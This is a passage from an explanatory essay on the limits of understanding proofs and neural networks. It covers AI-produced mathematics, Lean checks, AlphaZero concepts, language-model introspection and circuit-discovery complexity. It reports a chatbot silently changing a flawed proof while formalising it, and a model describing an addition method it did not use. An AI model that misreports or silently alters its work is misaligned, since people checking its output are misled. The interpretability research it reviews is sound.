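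Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that nobody has formalised. We can't infer much about the final error rate from these 17 withdrawals and revisions, because experts can't have read most of the 722 manuscripts closely yet.

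Some of the manuscripts are hard to read for reasons other than length. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called the writing in some of them AI slop. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Better writing could remove this kind of opacity, and publication would remove the kind that comes from withholding a proof. In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, but it has not released the text while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it.

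### When the checked proof is not the written one

Even a successful Lean check may establish less than it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and is itself negative at x = 0. The chatbot silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The check established the theorem but not the original argument.

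Bastounis and his colleagues found similar differences between the written paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's best-known result, its September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The paper bounds one quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the bound itself involves. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

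So mathematicians can have good reason to believe the theorem even when the paper they are studying is not the proof that the computer checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this claim concerns a method for every case, so an expert can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

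### Certainty without understanding

With enough patience, a person can check any single configuration in the four colour proof. Nobody can check them all, but an ordinary computer can, so the limit is a human one. Gonthier's formal proof gives people about as much certainty as mathematics offers, but it does not explain why four colours are enough.

Seven colours are enough for any map on a torus, the surface of a ring, and the reason is easy to grasp. The regions have at most six neighbours on average, so at least one region has six or fewer. If that region is removed and the rest are coloured with seven colours, at least one colour is left for it. This argument covers every map on a torus, but for flat maps it gives only six colours. To get down to four, people have had to handle hundreds of configurations one at a time. Someone who could hold all of them in mind would know that each is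 reducible but might still see no common reason.

A group of mathematicians can also produce a proof that is beyond any one reader. Many mathematicians wrote the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the algebra of symmetry. It fills tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta reports that no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI had formalised the whole proof. It found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The formal version makes the theorem more certain but is not meant for reading. Understanding of the proof is still divided among many specialists, who each know a part.

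### Must there be a shorter proof?

One might hope that every theorem that is short to state has a proof that a person can read. Logicians have known since the 1930s that this is false. Take a formal system S that can express ordinary arithmetic and proves only truths, and let G be the sentence "S has no proof of G with fewer than 10^100 symbols". (Kurt Gödel found a way to write sentences that refer to themselves like this.)

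1. Suppose S has a proof of G with fewer than 10^100 symbols. Then G is false. But S proves only truths, so this is impossible.
2. S therefore has no such proof, which is exactly what G states, so G is true.
3. S can also prove G, by going through every text with fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of G. There are only finitely many of these texts.

Every proof of G in S has at least 10^100 symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No finite agent could write one down, and not even an omniscient knower could find a shorter one, because none exists. Yet the first two steps are a short proof of G, but they assume that S proves only truths, which S itself cannot prove. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously, so a theorem that has only extremely long proofs from one set of axioms may have a short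 proof from another.

The halting theorem implies that no algorithm can calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, we could find out whether a program stops by searching all proofs up to that maximum for a proof of the statement "this program stops". If the program does stop, a record of its run is such a proof, so a failed search would mean that it runs forever. But Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So whatever formula we use to calculate a maximum, the shortest proofs of some relatively short statements will exceed it.

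These results leave open whether the four colour theorem is one of the hard cases. Sometimes a proof is long only because the method is poorly chosen. Programs like the one that settled the question about triples rely mostly on resolution, a rule that takes "A or B" and "not A or C" and concludes "B or C". In 1985 Armin Haken, Wolfgang Haken's son, proved that the shortest resolution proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes grows exponentially with n. Counting the pigeons and holes proves the same fact in one line. The 200-terabyte proof about triples might likewise shrink to a few pages if someone found the right concept, but nobody knows whether such a concept exists.

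For a given formal system, an algorithm could settle whether the four colour theorem has a proof of a million symbols, roughly the length of a long book, by trying every text of that length. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2,000,000 such texts, so no finite agent could finish the search this way. In a 1956 letter, Gödel asked John von Neumann how much faster a machine could find proofs than by trying every text, a question computer scientists later took up as the problem of whether P equals NP.

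## Machine concepts taught to people: AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters

Some proofs may be long only because nobody has found the right concept. Trained neural networks raise a related worry, that a machine may use concepts people do not have. In 2017 Humphreys and Rafael Alvarado (not the Alvarado of *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*) wrote about representational opacity, which arises when a system's representations do not match human concepts.

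Anyone with access can print a network's weights, but Duede points out that the network's formula usually can't be interpreted in terms of what it models. In a simple statistical formula that predicts the price of a house from its floor area and age, the number that multiplies the floor area is the price of an extra square metre. Nobody can interpret a number from the middle of a large network this way.

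Humphreys later gave two reasons for this, which Ratti (2026) sets out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. The first is that a network's representations are implicit, so people have to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. The second is that they are distributed, meaning that many units together represent one feature, and each unit helps represent many. Humphreys thought such representations might pick out aspects of the world that humans are "perhaps not even able to interpret", and he and Alvarado asked whether some representations are "permanently unknowable".

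Neither reason answers that question, because people can find a distributed feature if they know what to calculate. For example, the average mark of a school class depends on every mark, and each mark also affects the spread, but anyone can calculate both.

Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that we have no good reason to think that a network's units and weights stand for individual aspects of the world. He compares networks with highly idealised models such as the lattice gas, in which imaginary particles hop around a grid. The model as a whole can represent the flow of a fluid, and each point of the grid stands for a region, but the lines between the points correspond to nothing in a real fluid. If a unit in a network is like one of those lines, the question of what it stands for has no answer, even for an omniscient knower.

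### How a network works and what it has learned

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity. People may not know how a model gets from input to output, and they may not know what it has learned from its data. A climate simulation is opaque mainly in the first way, because the scientists who wrote its equations know which numbers stand for temperature and pressure. A deep network is usually opaque in both ways.

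Knowing how a network works is different from knowing what it has learned, and the difference matters when asking whether the limit is specific to humans or applies to any knower. A mind fast enough to follow all the arithmetic would know how the network worked, at least step by step, but might still not know what it had learned. A doctor who discovered that a network recognises cancer partly from a mark that one hospital prints on its scans would know something important about what the network had learned, without having followed any arithmetic.

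Ratti asks how much control scientists keep over methods like this. He calls it epistemic control and gives it two conditions, both of which come in degrees. The tracking condition requires that scientists can establish that a method meets the standards of their field. The tracing condition requires that at least some of them can explain, by those standards, how the method reached its result. The network with the hospital mark fails the tracking condition as long as nobody can tell what it is responding to.

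Humphreys thought that machine learning pushes people away from the centre of science. Ratti replies that this depends on what people want from machine learning. Biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer cannot learn it from a network with very many features, because they cannot match the network's parts to biological entities and processes. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data, the measure of success, and how to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

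These choices give scientists control over what the network is for and how they test it, but don't show what it has learned. Ratti himself adds that opaque tools can draw a field away from explanation and towards prediction, because the tools predict well. He seems to concede part of Humphreys' point here, since biologists who change their aims to suit a machine are no longer fully setting the standard.

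### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts because people have recorded their knowledge of the game for centuries and can measure how well someone plays. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, and its search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

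A network trained without any human games can still end up with human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many of them can be calculated accurately from the trained network's internal numbers. But this match may not hold in every layer of a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. However, accuracy would also fall if the deeper layers kept the familiar concepts in a form that the test could not detect.

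Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in one of the network's layers, which they write as a vector v with one number for each unit in that layer.

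They found these vectors as follows:

1. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it rates best and other lines that it rates lower.
2. The researchers put the positions from both lines through the network and recorded how active each unit in a layer was. Call these records z⁺ₜ for the position after t moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ for the position after t moves of a worse one.
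3. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ for which v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every t.

Here v·z is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by the matching number in v, so the inequality requires the concept to be at least as strongly present along the best line as along the worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring their signs, and keeping it small tends to make most of them zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so getting a useful answer requires a positive difference between the two lines. For a plan that avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

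Many vectors can satisfy these conditions for one position, and most are probably meaningless. To narrow the choice, Schut and colleagues also compared the best line with worse lines that branch off from it after one move, two moves and so on. They then collected prototypes of each concept, meaning other positions whose best continuations satisfy the same inequalities.

In one prototype, the black king is exposed on the right-hand side of the board, with White's queen and rooks aimed at it. Most players would capture on that side and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back and begins moving its pieces to the other side. This slow plan relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to improve its position, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but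 say that any such label oversimplifies it.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues passed the candidate concepts through two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the concept's prototypes as the finished program does. The researchers trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, the student improved faster than it would have with a meaningless vector. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

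The second filter removed the 27.1 per cent of remaining candidates that did not seem new. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every thousand candidates.

To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and compared the directions that the two sets of activity covered. They counted a concept as new if it contained information found only in the set from AlphaZero's games. They had used a similar comparison to choose which layers to search. With 17,184 positions, AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions than the human games in two late layers, although the input positions themselves covered fewer, so the difference was not simply due to more varied positions on the board.

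This is a reasonable measure of what is missing from human games, but people may know an idea and seldom play it because it looks too risky or too slow. The measure also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent human play, which may blur distinctions that matter to people.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four of the world's leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, took part. In the first of three phases, they tried to find the best continuation in a set of prototypes. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for these positions. Finally, they worked on new prototypes of the same concepts, and the researchers compared their results with those from the first phase.

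After studying, all four players agreed with AlphaZero's choices more often than before, and in their comments they seemed to understand and appreciate its plans. Learning was uneven, and Schut and colleagues also describe a case where it failed. In the journal version, they say only that the results suggest an improvement.

The last phase tests understanding better than asking the players to repeat solutions they had seen, because it uses new positions with the same underlying idea. For Beisbart, understanding includes the ability to reason about nearby cases. The players learned from examples alone. They received no definition in words, and they did not get the vector, which would have been of no use to them.

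Four people are a very small sample. If each player had been as likely to do worse as to do better, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. This calculation does not account for the size of the gains, and larger gains would be stronger evidence. But even large gains by four exceptional players would be weak evidence of how easily other people could learn the concepts.

The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because they had got used to the task, or because the second set of positions happened to be easier. A group that solved both sets without a lesson in between would have helped to rule this out. A harder problem is that the players may have learned something general about AlphaZero, for example that the answer is often a quiet move rather than the obvious attack. A second group could have tested for this by studying AlphaZero's play in positions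 that did not involve the concepts. If that group had improved just as much, the lessons would have taught AlphaZero's style rather than any particular concept.

Even a controlled experiment could not have shown that the players ended up with AlphaZero's concept, because two players, or a player and a network, may choose the same move for different reasons. The more new positions they agree on, the less likely their reasons are to be unrelated.

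The main limitation of the result is the teachability filter. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples, so the experiment could not have found one that was impossible to teach this way. The 97.6 per cent of vectors that the filter discarded were not necessarily beyond human understanding. Many probably represented nothing. Others may have represented something useful that the student network did not learn but a person might have, since people and networks learn differently. The search also excluded concepts that do not correspond to a single direction.

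### Are some concepts closed to humans?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a type of mind can be cognitively closed to a property, meaning that its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. The property may still be real, and another type of mind may grasp it easily. If humans are closed to a property, that is a limit on humans, not on every possible knower. McGinn's example was whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

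His best general argument compares humans with other animals. A rat cannot form the concept of an electron, no matter how long it is taught. Human brains also evolved for survival and reproduction, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if their concepts could cover everything that exists. Thomas Nagel made a similar point in 1986 by imagining a community of people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand Maxwell's equations, but the equations would still be true. Beings more capable than us might see us as we see that community.

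Daniel Dennett replied that animals are a poor comparison, because a rat cannot even understand the question to which electrons are the answer. People can use language to build new questions and concepts without any obvious limit. This weakens the argument but does not refute it, since someone may understand a question and still lack the concepts needed to answer it. People wondered why children resemble their parents long before anyone had the concept of a gene. They eventually found that concept, but this does not guarantee that people will always find the concepts they need.

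McGinn could hardly describe a concept that humans cannot grasp. Neural networks may help him a little, because even without grasping what a direction in a network represents, researchers can identify it, measure how it affects the network's play, and test whether anyone can learn to use it.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any other being can. His argument starts from the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can. A person with pencil and paper can do the same, so an alien or a machine could differ from us only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with tools. Deutsch also thinks that declaring part of the world inexplicable to us is no better than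 believing in the supernatural, since either belief could excuse any failure to explain.

The difficulty is that a person can run a program without understanding what it does. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules for handling the symbols. Similarly, someone who worked through AlphaZero's calculations on paper would eventually arrive at the queen's retreat but have no idea why it was good.

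A defender of Deutsch can answer that the program has to run in the person's brain, not on paper, and that learning can install it there. Children do acquire concepts they could not use before. But nobody has shown that a human brain can learn every possible program. Universality in Turing's sense also assumes unlimited memory. People can store as much as they like in notebooks and computers, but that may not help with a concept that requires holding ten thousand features in mind at once.

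In such a case, McGinn and Deutsch could agree that no human, as humans are now, will ever grasp the concept. But Deutsch would say that more memory and speed would be enough to grasp it, while McGinn would expect a mind to need different ways of forming concepts.

The AlphaZero experiment gives Deutsch some support. If the players' improvement was real, people can learn a concept that is absent from centuries of recorded human play. So the absence of a concept today is poor evidence that humans cannot learn it. For the same reason, representational opacity need not be essential.

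McGinn can accept all this, because he claims only that some concepts are closed to us, and one successful lesson does not contradict that. Chess was also a favourable subject, because AlphaZero and the players share the same board, pieces and rules. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine and apply familiar chess concepts in ways that go against human principles. A player who learns when to ignore a principle may have changed their priorities without acquiring a new kind of concept.

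A failed lesson would not have settled the matter either, because Deutsch could have said the course was too short. A more informative experiment would use concepts that student networks learn well and people do not, and give people much more time and better tools. If people still made no progress, this would count against his view, especially if the concepts did not seem to require much memory.

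### What a language model can put into words

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can describe things in words, but this helps people learn from them only if what the models use internally is available for them to describe. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal representations are available for a model to describe, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

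At each token of a text, and at each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in this list would affect the list at the final layer, from which the model's next token follows. If h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and token t, they averaged

∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over many pairs of tokens, with t′ at or after t, in a thousand texts. The result shows which words a given pattern of numbers would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Every token in the model's vocabulary gets a direction of its own. Combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

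When a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. So the technique does more than list words associated with the text.

The researchers also split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance but had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the inside parts of two concepts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside parts.

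The results were less one-sided for questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. Swapping the inside parts of two representations produced the expected new answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the outside parts did so in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant J-space directions fixed, so the outside parts had worked mostly by changing the inside parts.

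Other tasks bypass the J-space. In one experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so its description of the text no longer matched the information it was using to write.

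Asking a model what it is doing is unlikely to remove its opacity, because even a completely honest report would probably draw on only a small part of the processing. To learn about the rest, a person would have to examine the network itself, for instance by looking for the circuits that produce a behaviour.

This does not mean, however, that more than 90 per cent of a language model's knowledge lies beyond human concepts, because variance measures the size of the numbers rather than how much knowledge they carry. The technique also gives directions only to single tokens, so in its basic form it misses concepts that take several tokens to write. And it cannot find a concept for which people have no word, because it describes everything in the model's vocabulary. The search in AlphaZero could find such concepts because it did not rely on words, but it left people without words to describe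 them.

Some of what happens outside the J-space involves familiar concepts, such as a count of characters. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no number for the width appeared in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the width of a line, numbers did appear there, and it answered correctly on nearly every trial. A question can thus bring information into the J-space, but nobody yet knows how much of what remains outside it people could reach this way.

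## Searching a neural network for the circuit behind a behaviour

A circuit is a part of a neural network that produces one of its behaviours, such as adding two numbers or recognising a cat. In the simplest formal version, it is a set of units and the connections between them. The set is sufficient if it still gives the same answer as the whole network when all the other units are switched off. The whole network is always sufficient, so researchers look for small circuits, hoping that a person can understand a behaviour without following everything else the network does.

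### What a circuit would make transparent

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three things a person may know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one run on actual hardware and data. A person can have any of them without the others. For example, physicists who fly telescopes on balloons may fully understand their software and still get corrupted data, because cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment.

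Programmers usually start with an algorithm and then write the code. With a trained network, people have the code and can record any run, but they don't know the algorithm the network learned. They do know the procedure that adjusted the weights, but that is a different algorithm. Creel points out that even someone who has traced every unit will not know how much each one contributed to the result.

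Finding a circuit would narrow down where the learned algorithm is. Somebody would then have to work out what the circuit does, which can be hard even for a circuit of a few dozen units. Creel warns that following one path through a program is not enough to understand the program, since it may be the simplest path, such as one that leads straight to an error message. Local circuits have the same problem, because a local circuit agrees with the network on one input or a finite list of inputs, while a global circuit agrees with it on every possible input.

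### Trying every subset

The obvious way to find the smallest sufficient circuit is to test every set of components. A network with 40 components has 2^40 sets, or about 10^12, and a computer that tests a billion a second would finish in 18 minutes. With 300 components there are about 10^90 sets, and the same computer would need more than 10^63 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster could search a network of only 60 components in 18 minutes, because each extra component doubles the number of sets and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

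An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a search took n³ steps for n components, 300 components would take 27 million steps, and a computer a million times faster could handle networks a hundred times larger in the same time. Computer scientists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough test of whether a problem is tractable.

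NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One such problem is whether a network has a circuit of at most 20 units that gives the same answer as the whole network for a certain photograph. To check a candidate circuit, one switches off the other units, runs the network and compares the answers. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, which is equivalent to P differing from NP, but nobody has proved it. The hardness results about interpretability depend on this assumption or similar ones.

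### Questions about inputs

The first of these results were about a model's inputs, not its units. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would have got it accepted, or for the smallest set of its features that would have led to rejection whatever the rest of the paper was like. The author might also ask how many possible papers with certain features the software would accept.

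Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these questions are for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. The first, a perceptron, is a single unit that compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The second, a free binary decision diagram, is a flow chart that checks each input at most once on any route. The third is a neural network with several layers.

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
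|---|---|---|---|
| Can a change to at most k inputs reverse the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs settle the answer by themselves? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first question is easy for a perceptron because each input has a fixed effect on the sum. One can rank the inputs by how far changing each would move the sum towards the threshold, then change the most effective ones first. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no such ranking exists.

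Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder than any in NP. One example is finding a few inputs that settle a network's answer, which requires choosing the inputs and then establishing that the answer stays the same for every setting of the others. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem.

None of the three questions is easier for multilayer networks than for the other models, which fits the common opinion that such networks are harder to interpret. But Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability. Two of the three questions are tractable for a flow chart with a million boxes, though no person could grasp the whole chart. Complexity measures how quickly any agent could answer questions about a model, so it is better suited to finding limits on finite agents in general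 than limits specific to humans.

### Questions about circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the units inside a multilayer network. Their main results are these:

| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u or fewer units reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
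| Does removing some u or fewer units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can k or fewer units, given the values they had in another run, produce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k or fewer units include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
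| How many sufficient circuits of limited size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which units respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Polynomial | Open |

For a coNP problem, anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer. In the fifth question, that evidence is a set of k units whose removal changes the output.

Several of these questions stay hard even when the number of layers, the size of the weights and similar quantities are small. The fifth question is one of them, but it becomes tractable if the chosen group of units is small. Testing every subset of a group of 20 units takes about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is.

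Adolfi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit whose size is within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or arbitrarily close to it in proportion. The same is true of methods that use randomness or are allowed a few wrong answers. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation does not by itself rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most ten times the smallest size, but such a circuit might be of little use to a reader.

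A much weaker request is tractable. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is sufficient and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. One can find such a circuit for a given input as follows:

1. Put the units in any order and imagine removing them one by one. At the start the whole network gives the right output, and at the end, with nothing left, it does not.
2. Test the set that remains when half the units are gone. If it works, the breakdown comes later, and if it fails, the breakdown comes earlier.
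3. Keep halving the interval in this way until it contains one unit. The set just before that unit's removal works, and the set just after does not.

For a million units, this takes about 20 tests. But the circuit may contain almost the whole network, since the method guarantees only that one unit in it matters. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular search method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. That method removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably cannot solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look minimal in a few tests.

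### Circuits that hold beyond the test inputs

A circuit that agrees with the network on a thousand test images may disagree on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably agree with the network over a whole region of inputs. They require that for every input z within a distance ε of a chosen example,

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

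where f_G(z) is the network's output, f_C(z) is the circuit's output and δ is the largest difference they will tolerate. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the network so that both receive the same input, and give the combined network to a verifier. This is a program that tries to prove that no input in the region pushes the two outputs more than δ apart.

The tests used image-recognition networks of the kind that verification researchers normally use, which are much smaller than today's language models. Circuits found by sampling inputs could stop agreeing with the network after arbitrarily small changes to the input, whereas the certified circuits were guaranteed to agree with it throughout the region.

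Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so its output is always x₂.

The whole network is quasi-minimal, since removing v₁ breaks it although removing v₆ does not. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, which means that removing any single component breaks it. But one can remove v₂ and v₃ together, because they cancel. The set {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, since no part of it can go, and {v₁} is the smallest circuit of all. (As an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, Hadad and colleagues give the first five components. But removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so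 it is locally minimal too.)

Stronger guarantees of minimality take more checks. For a network of 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 checks, and finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million. Each check can be slow because it is a proof about a continuous range of inputs.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies removing inputs from a decision system, rather than units from a network, and shows how much the result can depend on the range of cases considered. In one example, a program classifies handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to preserve them on all 4^16 possible images, about 4.3 billion. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found a pair of images that the program classifies differently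 but that would look the same without that block.

Checking whether even one input can safely be removed is coNP-complete for programs in general. It was feasible here because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the possible images into boxes that a computer can compare with each other. An auditor of a large neural network has no such list of boxes.

### Do the theorems describe trained networks?

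A faster mind could check the climate run in the earlier example step by step, but in the hard circuit problems, extra speed would let it handle only a few more components. If P differs from NP, nothing that follows an algorithm, including a person or an AI system, can solve all of these problems in polynomial time. Quantum computers would probably not change this. Even the best general quantum search method, published by Lov Grover in 1996, would need about 10^45 steps for 300 components.

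These are limits on finite agents, since a computing agent with unlimited time could try every subset of units. For a given input, the difficulty is also more in finding a circuit than in knowing that it works. If someone happens to find a sufficient circuit of 20 units, anyone with a computer can quickly confirm that it works on that input, though confirming that no smaller one exists can be much harder.

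The theorems also concern worst cases, so they rule out only methods that work for every network. The answer for any particular network may still be easy to find, just as programmers can prove that particular programs stop despite the halting theorem. Researchers typically prove a problem NP-hard by showing how to build networks that encode some other hard problem, and a network trained on photographs need not resemble those networks.

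Experience with other NP-complete problems is encouraging. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Programs for this problem routinely solve industrial cases with very many variables, and one of them settled the question about Pythagorean triples. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate the NP-complete circuit questions into satisfiability and use the same programs. This does not work for finding a small circuit that is sufficient on all inputs, because that problem belongs to the harder class Σ₂ᵖ.

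Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with each other and often find circuits that fail outside the tests. This seems to be weak evidence about the networks, since Adolfi and colleagues themselves say the methods were solving an easier problem. It would be more informative to run exact solvers on trained networks of increasing size and measure how fast the running time grows.

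Engineers can also train networks to have smaller circuits. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described small language models they had trained with almost all weights fixed at zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark, were much smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. These models take more compute to train than ordinary models of similar ability, so the approach does not yet help with the most capable models.

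### Attribution graphs

The best-known attempt to trace circuits in large language models came from Anthropic in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method. Each unit in a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement for some of the model's layers, built from features that are easier to interpret, such as one that is active when the text is about Texas. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each affects the others and the answer. They first tried this on an 18-layer language model, then on one of Anthropic's commercial models.

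A graph can reveal an algorithm that nobody had written down. When the commercial model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, carrying the one, which was not how it had done the sum. The graph gave the researchers some of what Creel calls functional transparency, at least for sums of this kind.

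The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published examples from the successful cases. Reading a graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, reading the graphs for a million prompts would take one person about 1,500 working years.

When Anthropic (2025) released the tools to the public in May, it said the graphs only partly revealed the model's steps. One gap was attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one word to another. The original graphs showed what information moved, but not why the model attended to one word and not another. Two months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added such explanations in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from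 five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

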